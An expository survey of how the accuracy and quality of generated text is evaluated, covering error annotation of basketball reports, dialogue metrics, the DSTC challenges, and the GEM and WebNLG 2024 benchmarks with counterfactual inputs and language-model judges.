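The reports, each about 300 words long, came from three neural systems trained on RotoWire, a collection of human-written game reports paired with tables of statistics. Unlike an E2E description, a report of this length can't include everything in its input, so a missing fact doesn't count as an error.

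In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked annotators to mark each wrong word or phrase and label the type of error. The examples below are from their sample report, in which the Memphis Grizzlies beat the Phoenix Suns. The last column gives the number of errors in the 60 reports that teams later received for training.

| Type | Phrase in the report | What is wrong | Errors in 60 reports |
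|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "59-42" | The Grizzlies were behind 46–52 at half-time (two errors) | 474 |
| Word | "out-scored" | The Suns scored more in the first half | 334 |
| Name | "Monday" | The game was on a Wednesday | 317 |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" | He did, but for the Suns, and the sentence before is about a Grizzlies player | 51 |
| Not checkable | "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Checking it would take the data from every earlier game | 37 |

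A sixth type, for anything else, occurred once.

Annotators compare the report with what happened in the real game, not with the system's input. The three systems' reports often ended with the team's next opponent, although the input had no fixture list. The opponent was usually wrong, but if it happens to be right, it doesn't count as an error. Thomson and Reiter chose this rule because readers care whether a statement is true, and because good reports include likely inferences, such as that a Memphis home game took place in Memphis. Slot error rate would count both the correct opponent and the inferred location as additions.

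Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If a report gives Lou Williams another player's 30 points and six rebounds, an annotator could correct either the name or both numbers. Annotators are supposed to choose the correction with the fewest changes, which can be hard to find. One sentence mentions a "Dwyane Dragic", who doesn't exist. Two annotators marked seven errors in it and the third marked nine, because they disagreed about which real player it described.

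### How reliable the list of errors is

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. To qualify, workers had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the eighteen who took the test, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed took the job, and each annotated every report, earning $8 per report for about 25 minutes' work. With fees and screening, each report cost about $30. An error went on the final list if at least two of the three annotators had found it.

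The first 21 reports contained 418 errors. Agreement among the three annotators on error type was high, with a kappa of 0.79. All three gave the same type for 237 of the errors. For another 117, one annotator had marked nothing, usually because they had missed the error.

For the shared task, Thomson and Reiter extended the collection to 90 reports with 1,836 errors. Teams received 60 reports with the errors marked. The other 30, with 622 errors, were the test set, which teams saw only after submitting their methods.

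In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) later had four people review the 796 errors on which the annotators had not fully agreed. At least three of the four confirmed 759 of them. If the unanimous errors are also right, 98% of the list is valid. Three of the reviewers were the original annotators, so the check was not independent, though they did not see their earlier answers. Each annotator had found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the corrected list, and any two together had found at least 96%.

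*The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) treats the three rounds of annotation as repeats of one experiment. The rounds averaged 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors per report, giving a CV\* of 3.6, which is good by ReproNLP's standards. But the ranking of the three systems was different in every round. Each round had only 7 to 13 reports per system, all on different games, so the list of errors is much better suited to testing error detectors than to ranking these generators.

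### Four teams look for the errors

Most meta-evaluation correlates a metric's scores with human ratings. In this task, the organisers compared each method's list of errors with the annotators' list:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{errors flagged correctly}}{\text{all places flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{errors flagged correctly}}{\text{all errors in the text}}$$

If a text has 10 errors and a method flags 8 places, 6 of them correctly, the method's precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. Both figures are necessary because a method that flagged every word would have perfect recall but low precision.

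Four teams took part. Laval University used a program to highlight suspicious words, with table lookups for names and numbers and a trained classifier for the other types, and one annotator then marked the errors with the highlights as a guide. Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF) used rules to turn the game data into simple true sentences. Their program then selected the true sentences most similar to each sentence of the report, and a language model compared them to find the errors. The National Institute of Japanese Literature wrote rules for names and words and trained a classifier to work out what each number referred to. It was the only team to use the human-written report of the same game. Eurecom, a French engineering school, extracted claims such as "18 points", identified the player and looked up the figure.

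In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) report the results on the 30 test reports. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Method | All errors | Names | Numbers | Words | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and person | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.75 |
| Charles-UPF | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.51 | – / 0 |
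| Japanese Literature | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.35 | – / 0 |
| Laval, program only | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.36 | – / 0 |
| Eurecom | 0.31 / 0.08 | – / 0 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.01 | – / 0 |

Laval's combined method found about the same share of the errors as one of the original annotators working without help. The highlights therefore seem to have saved time more than they improved the result. Charles-UPF, the best automatic entry, found about 430 of the 622 errors and raised about 140 false alarms.

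That was a large advance on Relation Generation, the metric that developers of basketball generators had been using. Relation Generation extracts facts from a report and checks them against the data. On the first 21 reports, it caught 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect other types. Two of the three generators had high scores on this metric, above 0.87, yet the annotators found averages of 17 and 19 errors per report.

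### Errors that need a calculation

Every automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. One of these was in the sentence "The only other Net to reach double figures in points was Ben McLemore". To verify it, a program has to check that McLemore played for the Nets and scored at least ten points, which takes one lookup. It then has to find every other Net who scored ten or more and check that the report has already mentioned them all. Charles-UPF's program examines each sentence separately, so it can't tell which players the report has already mentioned. Eurecom's handles only claims that correspond directly to a value in the data.

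Context errors go undetected for a similar reason. Isaiah Thomas did score 15 points, so the sentence agrees with the table. It is misleading only because of the sentence before it.

Another 26 of the missed errors were in comparisons between the teams, such as a claim that one team outscored the other in a quarter that ended 28–28. But 27 of the 84 were in simple statements, such as one that gave a player's statistics under another player's name, so complexity only partly explains the misses. Thomson and Reiter expect the harder errors to become a larger share of all errors as generators stop making the easy ones.

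### Language models as error markers

Large language models can read a whole report together with its tables, which removes one obstacle. In *OpeNLGauge*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) had five open-weight models mark errors and a sixth merge their lists. They tested this on 40 basketball texts from Thomson and Reiter's data, without training the models on the domain. Five experts judged that 303 of the 366 reported errors (83%) were real and correctly located. The explanation was fully correct for 63%.

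This precision is somewhat higher than Charles-UPF's 0.76, but the experts judged each flag directly, which is probably more lenient than matching it against a list. Kartáč and colleagues did not measure recall. The models' 303 correct flags average 7.6 per report, while the full collection averages 20.4 errors per report. If the 40 reports were typical, the models found well under half of the errors, although one flag can cover several.

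In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used new data to be sure that the models had not seen it in training. They generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and paid crowd workers who had passed a test to mark the errors in 1,200 of the texts. The strongest models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually agreed with the workers as closely as two workers agreed with each other.

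That was a low standard, however. The researchers inspected a sample of the workers' annotations and considered only 45% fully correct. They considered 50% of the language models' annotations fully correct, in a sample that also included a task on propaganda. These samples took equal numbers from every error category, so rare and difficult errors count for more than they would in ordinary use. Some categories, such as "misleading" and "incoherent", are also more open to interpretation than a wrong score. Even so, some of the models' mistakes were plain misreadings, such as a claim that the data had no wind speeds when it did.

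Neither study establishes whether the gap has closed, because neither reports recall on the 2021 test set. Both also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better at the arithmetic and table searches that the earlier programs got wrong. Running current models on the 30 test reports would cost little, but the reports and their error lists have been public for years, so new models may have been trained on them. Reports on new games would make a fairer test. Some researchers still rely on people to find errors. *Input Matters* (2025) adapts Thomson and Reiter's manual method to language models' summaries of play-by-play basketball records.

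### The price of a checkable criterion

When annotators are asked to mark specific errors, the right answer is usually clear. For 697 of the 796 errors under review, none of the four reviewers thought that others might reasonably disagree. A developer also learns more from a list of errors than from an average rating. For example, the newest of the three generators made fewer number errors than the other two but more context errors, which an overall score would not have shown.

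The cost of finding each error rises as generators improve. If a report contains 20 errors and costs $30 to annotate, each error costs $1.50 to find. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a publishable sports report should have fewer than one error, and ideally 0.1. At that rate, annotators would have to read ten reports, for $300, to find one error.

Automatic methods face a similar difficulty. Charles-UPF's program raised between four and five false alarms per report. Thomson and colleagues had 40 human-written reports checked and found about 1.6 errors in each, on average. If the program raised as many false alarms on these reports, only about one in five of its flags would be right. In the same experiment, Thomson and colleagues planted 355 errors to keep the annotators alert, much as the 2020 proposal had planned to use altered texts. The annotators found 94% of the planted errors.

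The human-written reports also had more than three uncheckable statements each, while the generated reports had about one each, probably because the journalists knew things that were not in the tables. Counting these statements as errors would penalise writers for being better informed.

The count treats all errors as equally serious. It also does not measure how informative a report is, since a report that gave only the final score could be free of errors.

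The method depends less on basketball than the programs do. Thomson and colleagues tried it on one German basketball report, one English baseball report and two descriptions of Wikipedia tables, and the error types needed little change. For the tables, they counted wrong dates separately from other wrong names. Annotators still have to know the subject, and Thomson and Reiter doubt that crowd workers could check medical texts. They suggest a limit of one error per thousand reports for such texts.

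## Dialogue: judging replies in context

A basketball report has one set of facts to get right, whereas a good reply can take a conversation in many directions. If a user writes "I'm thinking of going to the museum on Sunday", a chatbot could answer "Good choice, entry is free now", "Which rooms interest you most?" or "Take an umbrella, they're forecasting rain". These replies share no words, so if one is the reference, the other two get a BLEU score of zero.

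Good replies to the same message can differ in meaning, whereas good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem. A low BERTScore between two such replies would correctly reflect their different meanings, but it wouldn't show whether either reply is good. Adding more reference replies helps only a little, because nobody can write down every sensible reply.

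A reply can also suit the conversation without telling the user anything. Here are three replies to "When does the museum reopen?":

| Reply | Appropriate | Gives the user the needed fact | Amount of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Yes | No | None |
| "On Monday at ten" | Yes | Yes | Small |
| "It has 40,000 objects, among them a Roman mosaic" | No | No | Large |

"I don't know" fits almost any question, so a chatbot that always gave this answer would rarely be inappropriate, but it would never be useful. The reply about the mosaic has the most content but contains none of the facts this user needs (*N*).

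### Comparing replies with a reference

Dialogue researchers had nevertheless adopted BLEU from translation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested it on casual Twitter conversations and technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system. From each source they took 20 conversations, each with five possible next replies: one drawn at random, three from different programs and one written by a person. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, and 23 of them agreed well enough to be included. The table gives Spearman correlations over the 100 replies from each source.

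| Compared with the human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to word pairs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric correlated significantly with the human ratings on the Ubuntu data. Noisy ratings can't be the reason, since the two halves of the panel agreed almost perfectly. The random replies should also have made the test easier. With 100 replies, the correlations are imprecise (the 95% interval for 0.36 is about 0.17 to 0.52), but even 0.52 would be modest. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, the correlation of 0.36 fell to 0.20, so part of it came from matches that have little to do with meaning.

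Metrics based on word vectors also scored some bad replies highly. In one conversation, a user said they had never felt sadder, and these metrics gave a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you", probably because "happy" is close to "welcome" in the reference. Liu and colleagues did not ask about informativeness. They thought it was unimportant for much of Twitter and closely tied to appropriateness on Ubuntu, so their results don't cover the problem with "I don't know".

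These metrics also performed poorly on better chatbots. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) compared three chatbots' answers to offensive messages. Annotators preferred BlenderBot 2.0 in 44% of its comparisons, GPT-3 in 27% and a smaller model in 18%. Their BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.009, 0.008 and 0.008, and BLEURT scored the smaller model highest by a narrow margin. The references were also doubtful, as annotators considered both answers bad in 23% of the comparisons that included the original human answer.

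### Scoring a reply from the conversation

A reference-free metric can use the conversation instead. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) starts from RoBERTa, a pre-trained network similar to BERT, and trains it further on ordinary conversations. One part of the metric hides each word of the reply in turn and records the probability the network gives to that word. High probabilities suggest that the reply is natural and understandable.

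A second part measures relevance and interest. Its training data are pairs of a conversation and a reply. In some pairs the reply is the one that a person really gave, and in others it comes from a different conversation. The network learns to output the probability that a pair is genuine, which takes no human ratings. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the ideal output for a reply *r* in a context *x* is

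$$P(\text{genuine} \mid x, r) = \frac{p(r \mid x)}{p(r \mid x) + p(r)}$$

Here $p(r \mid x)$ is how often the reply follows this context and $p(r)$ is how often it occurs overall. If "I don't know" makes up 1% of all replies and 1% of replies to the question about the museum, it scores 0.5. If "On Monday at ten" makes up 0.01% of all replies but 0.19% of replies to this question, it scores 0.95. An off-topic reply scores near zero. The score can therefore measure both relevance and interest, because it is lower for replies that don't fit the context and for replies that would fit any context. However, it doesn't measure whether a reply is true, so "On Tuesday at ten" would probably score as high.

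USR combines its parts into an overall score using a regression whose weights come from human ratings, although Mehri and Eskenazi call the metric unsupervised. They tested it on conversations from Topical-Chat, where speakers discuss given facts, and PersonaChat, where speakers play described characters. Six dialogue researchers supplied the ratings.

| Spearman correlation for single replies | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
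|---|---|---|
| Second part of USR, with "maintains context" | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Second part of USR, with "interesting" | 0.49 | 0.26 |

USR's correlation with ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and between 0.41 and 0.47 on PersonaChat, depending on the coefficient. METEOR, the best metric that uses a reference, reached at most 0.39 on Topical-Chat and 0.27 on PersonaChat. Mehri and Eskenazi also report a perfect system-level Spearman correlation for USR on both collections, but these had only five and four systems. A simple word-overlap score also ranked the four PersonaChat systems perfectly, although its correlation with ratings of single replies was at most 0.14. That score is easy to cheat, since a program that always output the ten most common words and punctuation marks beat a trained chatbot by 3.6 points on Topical-Chat.

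For a second metric, FED, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used the reaction that a reply is likely to get. DialoGPT is a language model trained on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. For each of 18 qualities, they wrote a few positive reactions $a_i$ and negative reactions $b_j$. The score of a reply *r* in a context *c* is

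$$\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid c, r) \;-\; \sum_j \log P(b_j \mid c, r)$$

For interest, a positive reaction is "Wow! Very interesting" and a negative one is "That's really boring". If their log-probabilities are −14 and −17, the reply scores −14 − (−17) = 3. For relevance, the metric must rely mainly on complaints such as "That's not relevant", because people rarely say that a reply is relevant.

With the largest model, FED's scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.41 for interest but only 0.15 for relevance, the quality that contributed most to raters' overall impression of a reply. FED also scored interest from the reply alone, without the earlier conversation.

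Judging replies one at a time can mislead, even when the judges are people. In the FED data, raters gave single replies by Google's chatbot Meena an average of 4.19 out of 5 and human replies 3.85. The order was reversed for whole conversations, which averaged 4.11 for Meena and 4.60 for humans.

### The Dialog System Technology Challenge

DSTC, the Dialog System Technology Challenge, has run shared tasks since 2013. The first were for programs that track what a user wants, for instance from a bus timetable, and later ones covered other dialogue problems. Its three most recent editions each had a track for metrics of open-domain dialogue (conversation without a fixed task). The latest, DSTC12, held its workshop on 28 August 2025. In June 2026 the DSTC website had only a notice to stay tuned for a thirteenth edition.

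All three tracks used Spearman correlations, averaged over quality criteria, which the organisers call dimensions. The last two columns give these averages on the hidden test data.

| Edition and test | Test data | Dimensions | Teams | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC10, replies | 18,641 replies | 1 or 4 per dataset | 9 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| DSTC11, three languages, replies | 4,839 turns | 4 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
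| DSTC11, three languages, dialogues | 277 dialogues | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DSTC11, reworded English, replies | 2,105 turns | 4 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| DSTC11, reworded English, dialogues | 59 dialogues | 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| DSTC12, dialogues | 120 dialogues | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For DSTC10, Zhang, Sedoc and their fellow organisers gave teams 14 public datasets for development and kept five others hidden. They barred teams from training on human ratings, because metrics trained that way often fail on new conversations. The baseline, AM-FM, combined a score for the reply's similarity to the sentence before it with a score based on the probability that a language model gave the reply in that conversation.

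Every team did worse on the hidden data. The winner, Team 5, fell from 0.39 to 0.30. Team 7, which had led on the development data by a wide margin, fell from 0.52 to 0.02. The organisers do not describe its method, so the cause is unknown, but a metric tuned too closely to the public ratings would show a similar drop. The baseline rose from 0.14 to 0.18.

The winner also depended on how the organisers averaged the correlations. Two of the hidden datasets had ratings on four dimensions each and the other three had ratings on only one, so the first two supplied eight of the eleven correlations. If each dataset had counted equally, Team 1 would have beaten Team 5 by 0.31 to 0.28.

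### One format and three languages

The rating dimensions in DSTC10 varied from dataset to dataset, and the organisers planned afterwards to unify them. For the next edition, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues put all the data into one format and defined eight dimensions (*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, 2023). Single replies were rated for appropriateness, relevance, content richness and grammatical correctness, and whole dialogues for coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality.

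A common definition may not be a useful one. A reply is defined as rich in content if it is informative, with long sentences that mention several things. The reply about the mosaic is therefore richer than "On Monday at ten". The dimension measures how much content a reply has, whether or not the user needs it.

D'Haro (2022), in *Call for Participation DSTC11*, had asked for metrics that could explain their scores as well as agree with people, but the ranking used only the correlations. Team 4 won on single replies in both tasks. It combined several trained networks with a prompt that had ChatGPT rate each dimension, and learned the weights from development data. The languages differed widely:

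| Single replies | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Team 4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Team 5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Team 7 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Each language had a different mixture of conversations, so language alone does not explain these differences. The Spanish replies were translations that kept the ratings people had given the originals. A metric could therefore do well in Spanish without detecting replies that would seem odd to a Spanish speaker.

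The results for whole dialogues are weaker evidence. The Spanish test had only three dialogues but made up a third of the final score. Without it, Team 4's average falls from 0.69 to 0.62, and the baseline's falls from 0.50 to 0.35. On reworded English, no team beat the baseline, but with only 59 dialogues the difference could be due to chance.

Good ratings were hard to get. The organisers recruited English raters on Mechanical Turk and drew on a pool of workers already used for language evaluations. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues report that without this pool, agreement between raters was close to random.

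### Asking the users

For DSTC12, the people who held the conversations also rated them. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that six students talked to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for about 15 turns at a time. After each conversation, the student filled in a survey covering ten dimensions: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality.

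Teams could use only open language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, a limit meant to encourage efficient methods. The baseline, which only prompted Llama-3-8B to score each dimension from 1 to 5, beat both teams. Its correlation was 0.39 for non-repetition and 0.38 for overall quality, but slightly negative for trust, skill and proactivity.

The official average ignores minus signs because the organisers suspected that some dimensions had been scored in reverse. An evaluator therefore gets credit even for ranking conversations backwards, and random numbers should score about 0.07 on 120 conversations. With the signs kept, the baseline averages 0.12, Team 2 0.09 and Team 1 0.06, which puts Team 2 ahead of Team 1 instead of behind it.

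The questions were part of the problem. The survey asked students whether the chatbot seemed skilled and whether it seemed talented, but the baseline's prompt defined both in almost identical words, as providing accurate and relevant information. The resulting correlations were −0.10 for skill and 0.10 for talent.

The reliability of the students' ratings is also unknown. Each student rated about 20 conversations that nobody else had taken part in, so the organisers could not measure agreement. One strict student would lower a sixth of the scores. Users know best whether a conversation helped them, but without a measure of agreement, nobody can tell how high a perfect metric could score.

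All the evaluators favoured Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why correlations fell so far between the development and test data. Shared preferences like this are a general problem with language-model judges. The size limit excluded the larger models that researchers commonly use as judges, so the low correlations do not show how well those models would do.

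A second task was to build programs that detect unsafe replies. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen unsafe reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Evaluator | Several languages | Cultural norms |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 |
| Baseline (Llama Guard) | 0.810 | 0.513 |

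Translation into other languages hardly affected the best program's performance, but no program could detect replies that break a local custom or law. The organisers suggest that further training made the teams' models forget cultural knowledge. The results don't require this explanation, since scores from guessing alone would vary by about 0.03 in either direction on 437 replies. The labels may also be part of the problem, because GPT-4o decided which replies broke a norm and only one graduate student checked its decisions, although the source collection covers 50 countries.

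### Dimensions that keep changing

DSTC's organisers provided hidden test sets, a common file format and baselines that anyone can run, and they left the DSTC12 competitions open as benchmarks. But the dimensions being rated changed between editions. Only relevance and overall quality appear by name in both DSTC11 and DSTC12, and relevance applied to single replies in DSTC11 but to whole conversations in DSTC12. Informativeness was dropped. Developers therefore can't track a metric's progress from one edition to the next, which they can do in translation, at least while WMT keeps the same kind of rating.

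Even if the dimensions had stable names, which ones matter would still depend on the conversation. The DSTC12 students talked about finding an apartment, something that was bothering them and something silly, among other topics. An upset user may want empathy, while someone looking for an apartment probably cares more about capability. The official average weights both dimensions equally in every conversation.

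Users may not agree on the weights even for the same conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi calculated how each USR rater arrived at an overall score, and found that one gave most weight to naturalness while another gave more to the use of knowledge. They suggest adjusting USR's weights to the application, or even to the individual user. Developers could then use the same parts of a metric for many kinds of dialogue, but could compare overall scores only between systems evaluated with the same weights.

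## GEM: one benchmark for many generation tasks

DSTC's organisers had trouble keeping their measures stable even within dialogue. In 2021 more than fifty researchers began GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics), a project that covers many kinds of text. In *The GEM Benchmark*, Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) say they wanted a "living benchmark", in which organisers would replace datasets once systems had solved them and anyone could contribute new metrics, system outputs or analyses. The project was inspired partly by discussions at the 2020 EvalNLGEval workshop, they write.

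### Eleven datasets and no ranking

Members proposed 35 datasets and voted on them. The eleven they chose cover 18 languages:

| Kind of text | Datasets | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| From data | 6 | Describe restaurants, table cells or database facts, or use a given set of words in a sentence |
| Summaries | 3 | Summarise news or how-to articles |
| Dialogue | 1 | Word a virtual assistant's reply |
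| Simplification | 1 | Rewrite a sentence in simpler words |

GEM left out translation because WMT already covered it. It also left out stories and poems because methods for evaluating them were even less adequate than those for other texts. The narrower scope made the benchmark more manageable but excluded some of the tasks that most needed better metrics.

Each dataset has a data card, a document that describes its collection method, limitations and intended use. The organisers also cleaned some of the data. In XSum, a collection of news summaries, the reference summaries often contain facts missing from the article. The organisers trained a classifier on 500 hand-checked pairs of article and summary, then kept only the pairs in the dataset that it rated as faithful with a probability above 0.8.

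The same program calculates the scores for all the datasets. It includes BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT, along with QuestEval, which tests whether the generated text and the text it is compared with give the same answers to questions. It also measures the variety of the wording, the length of the output and the size of the model.

GEM's website showed these numbers in an interactive chart with an axis for each measure and a line for each system. GEM does not combine them into a ranking. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that a ranking encourages developers to raise one score even if everything else gets worse, and that no single score describes a generated text well.

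The cost of this choice is already visible in the baseline results. These are the scores of four systems on the validation part of the cleaned E2E restaurant data:

| System | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 46.9 | 0.950 | 0.252 | 139 |
| TGen | 46.0 | 0.949 | 0.412 | 140 |
| BART | 43.5 | 0.948 | 0.190 | 149 |
| T5 | 43.0 | 0.945 | 0.384 | 125 |

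The LSTM leads on BLEU and BERTScore but comes third on BLEURT. T5 is last on BLEU and second on BLEURT, and BART has the largest vocabulary but the lowest BLEURT score. A developer choosing among the four models has to decide which column matters, without guidance from the benchmark. The table also has no measure of wrong or missing facts, such as slot error rate.

GEM also introduced challenge sets, most of which alter the inputs or select difficult ones. For WebNLG, one set replaces the numbers in the database facts with random ones. Others shuffle the order of the facts or add typing errors. For summarisation, some sets use articles about Covid-19, which is more recent than the systems' training data. If a system does much worse on such a set, its ordinary score overstated its ability.

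### How far GEM spread

*GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second version a year later, which allows benchmarking "in a single line of code", according to its subtitle. This version covers nine tasks, including paraphrasing, question generation and slide generation, according to *Dolphin* (2023), a benchmark for Arabic text generation.

GEM's common software does not seem to have become standard. In the papers from 2023 that Schmidtová and colleagues read, authors gave no implementation details for most of the metrics they used. A reference to GEM's program would have supplied those details. For GEM's own shared task in 2024, the organisers calculated the data-to-text scores with a script adapted from WebNLG's 2020 round.

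That shared task also had fewer participants than the organisers had prepared for. Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*, report that about 40 teams registered and nine submitted texts, one of which later withdrew. No teams took part in two of the three planned summarisation tasks, and only one took part in the third, on Swahili news. Seven teams took part in the data-to-text task.

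### WebNLG

The 2024 task builds on WebNLG, a series of shared tasks held in 2017, 2020 and 2023. The input is a small set of facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of subject, property and object. For example, two triples give Nie Haisheng's date of birth and occupation, and a good output is "Nie Haisheng is a fighter pilot born on October 13th 1964". The 2020 round added Russian and a reverse task, extracting the triples from a text. The 2023 round was about languages with little training data.

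As in E2E, the input fixes *N*, the facts that the text should convey. But WebNLG has far more properties (220 in the 2020 test set) than E2E has attributes (eight), so it is hard to write search patterns for all of them. In all three rounds, raters put the human-written texts in the best group of systems, or occasionally the second best.

By 2024 the WebNLG data had been online for years, and large language models had probably been trained on them. A model might also have learned the facts from Wikipedia. If the input states that Barack Obama was born in 1961 and the output repeats this, nobody can tell whether the model took the year from the input or from its training data.

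### Altered facts

The organisers therefore used three versions of each input, following a proposal by Axelsson and Skantze. The factual version is correct. The counterfactual version replaces the original entities with other real ones of the same type, so that Lady Gaga is born in 1961. If a system given this version writes that she was born in 1986, her real birth year, it has relied on its training data instead of the input. The fictional version uses names and values invented by a language model, such as Wonyer Lator, born in 4397.

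Half of the inputs came from WebNLG's 2020 test set. The other half described people in Wikidata, another public database, using 74 properties that do not occur in WebNLG. This gave six test sets. For the evaluation, the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each set, 30 for each size from two to seven triples. Participants received no training data and could submit texts in nine languages. All seven teams submitted English texts, three submitted Spanish and three submitted Swahili.

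Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) published the human evaluation results for English and Spanish in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. At least two crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria: no omissions, no additions, grammaticality and fluency. Workers first had to pass a qualification test, which only 15% of candidates for English and 22% of candidates for Spanish did. The language-model judges were told that only agreement with the input mattered, not real-world truth.

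Additions are the criterion on which reliance on memory should be most visible, because a remembered fact is not in the input. The table gives the mean human ratings for the six systems that covered all the English test sets:

| System | Method | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Two prompted language models, shown similar WebNLG examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
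| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral 7B, a few triples at a time | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama 2 7B, trained on examples written by GPT-4 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then rewriting by a small neural network | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

RDFpyrealb is a useful control because it has no stored knowledge of the world. Its ratings hardly change on counterfactual inputs, so the raters were probably not marking texts down just because the content was odd. The other systems' drops of about 0.3 to 0.6 on these inputs therefore likely reflect real declines in text quality.

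But memory explains only part of them. It should cause the most trouble when a familiar name is paired with a wrong fact, and much less when the name is invented. Three systems fit this pattern, but DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worst on the fictional inputs, perhaps because strange names and values are hard to put into sentences. The ratings also combine all kinds of additions. Counting how often a system replaced an altered fact with the true one would test the use of memory more directly, but Sedoc and colleagues do not report this.

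### Automatic scores depend on the references

Mille and colleagues had crowd workers write one new English reference text for each of the 1,080 inputs, and scored the systems with BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. The factual WebNLG inputs already had references, so the same outputs can be scored against both old and new ones. Against one randomly chosen WebNLG reference per input, SaarLST had the lowest BLEU of the seven systems, 25.6. Against the new references it scored 29.7 and came fourth, while DCU-NLG-Small fell from third to sixth. DCU-NLG-Small's neural component had been tuned with BLEU on WebNLG data, which favoured it on the older references. On these inputs, the raters gave SaarLST the highest score of the seven for avoiding omissions and DCU-NLG-Small the lowest.

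For Wikidata inputs, five of the six systems had a higher BLEU on the counterfactual inputs than on the factual ones. DCU-NLG-PBN, for example, rose from 24.0 to 30.3. The raters, however, gave the counterfactual texts lower scores on nearly every criterion. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the quality of the new references but have not found the cause.

### Rankings by raters, metrics and judges

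Four language models rated the same texts as the human raters, using the same definitions: o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The three commercial models cost less than $60 in total. Sedoc and colleagues ranked the six systems by the average of the four models' scores and compared this ranking with the human one. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings are in the first row below. The other rows are calculated in the same way from the published scores, averaged over the six test sets.

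| Ranking by | No omissions | No additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| METEOR | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| chrF++ | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| BLEU, BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

(BLEU and BERTScore rank the systems identically.)

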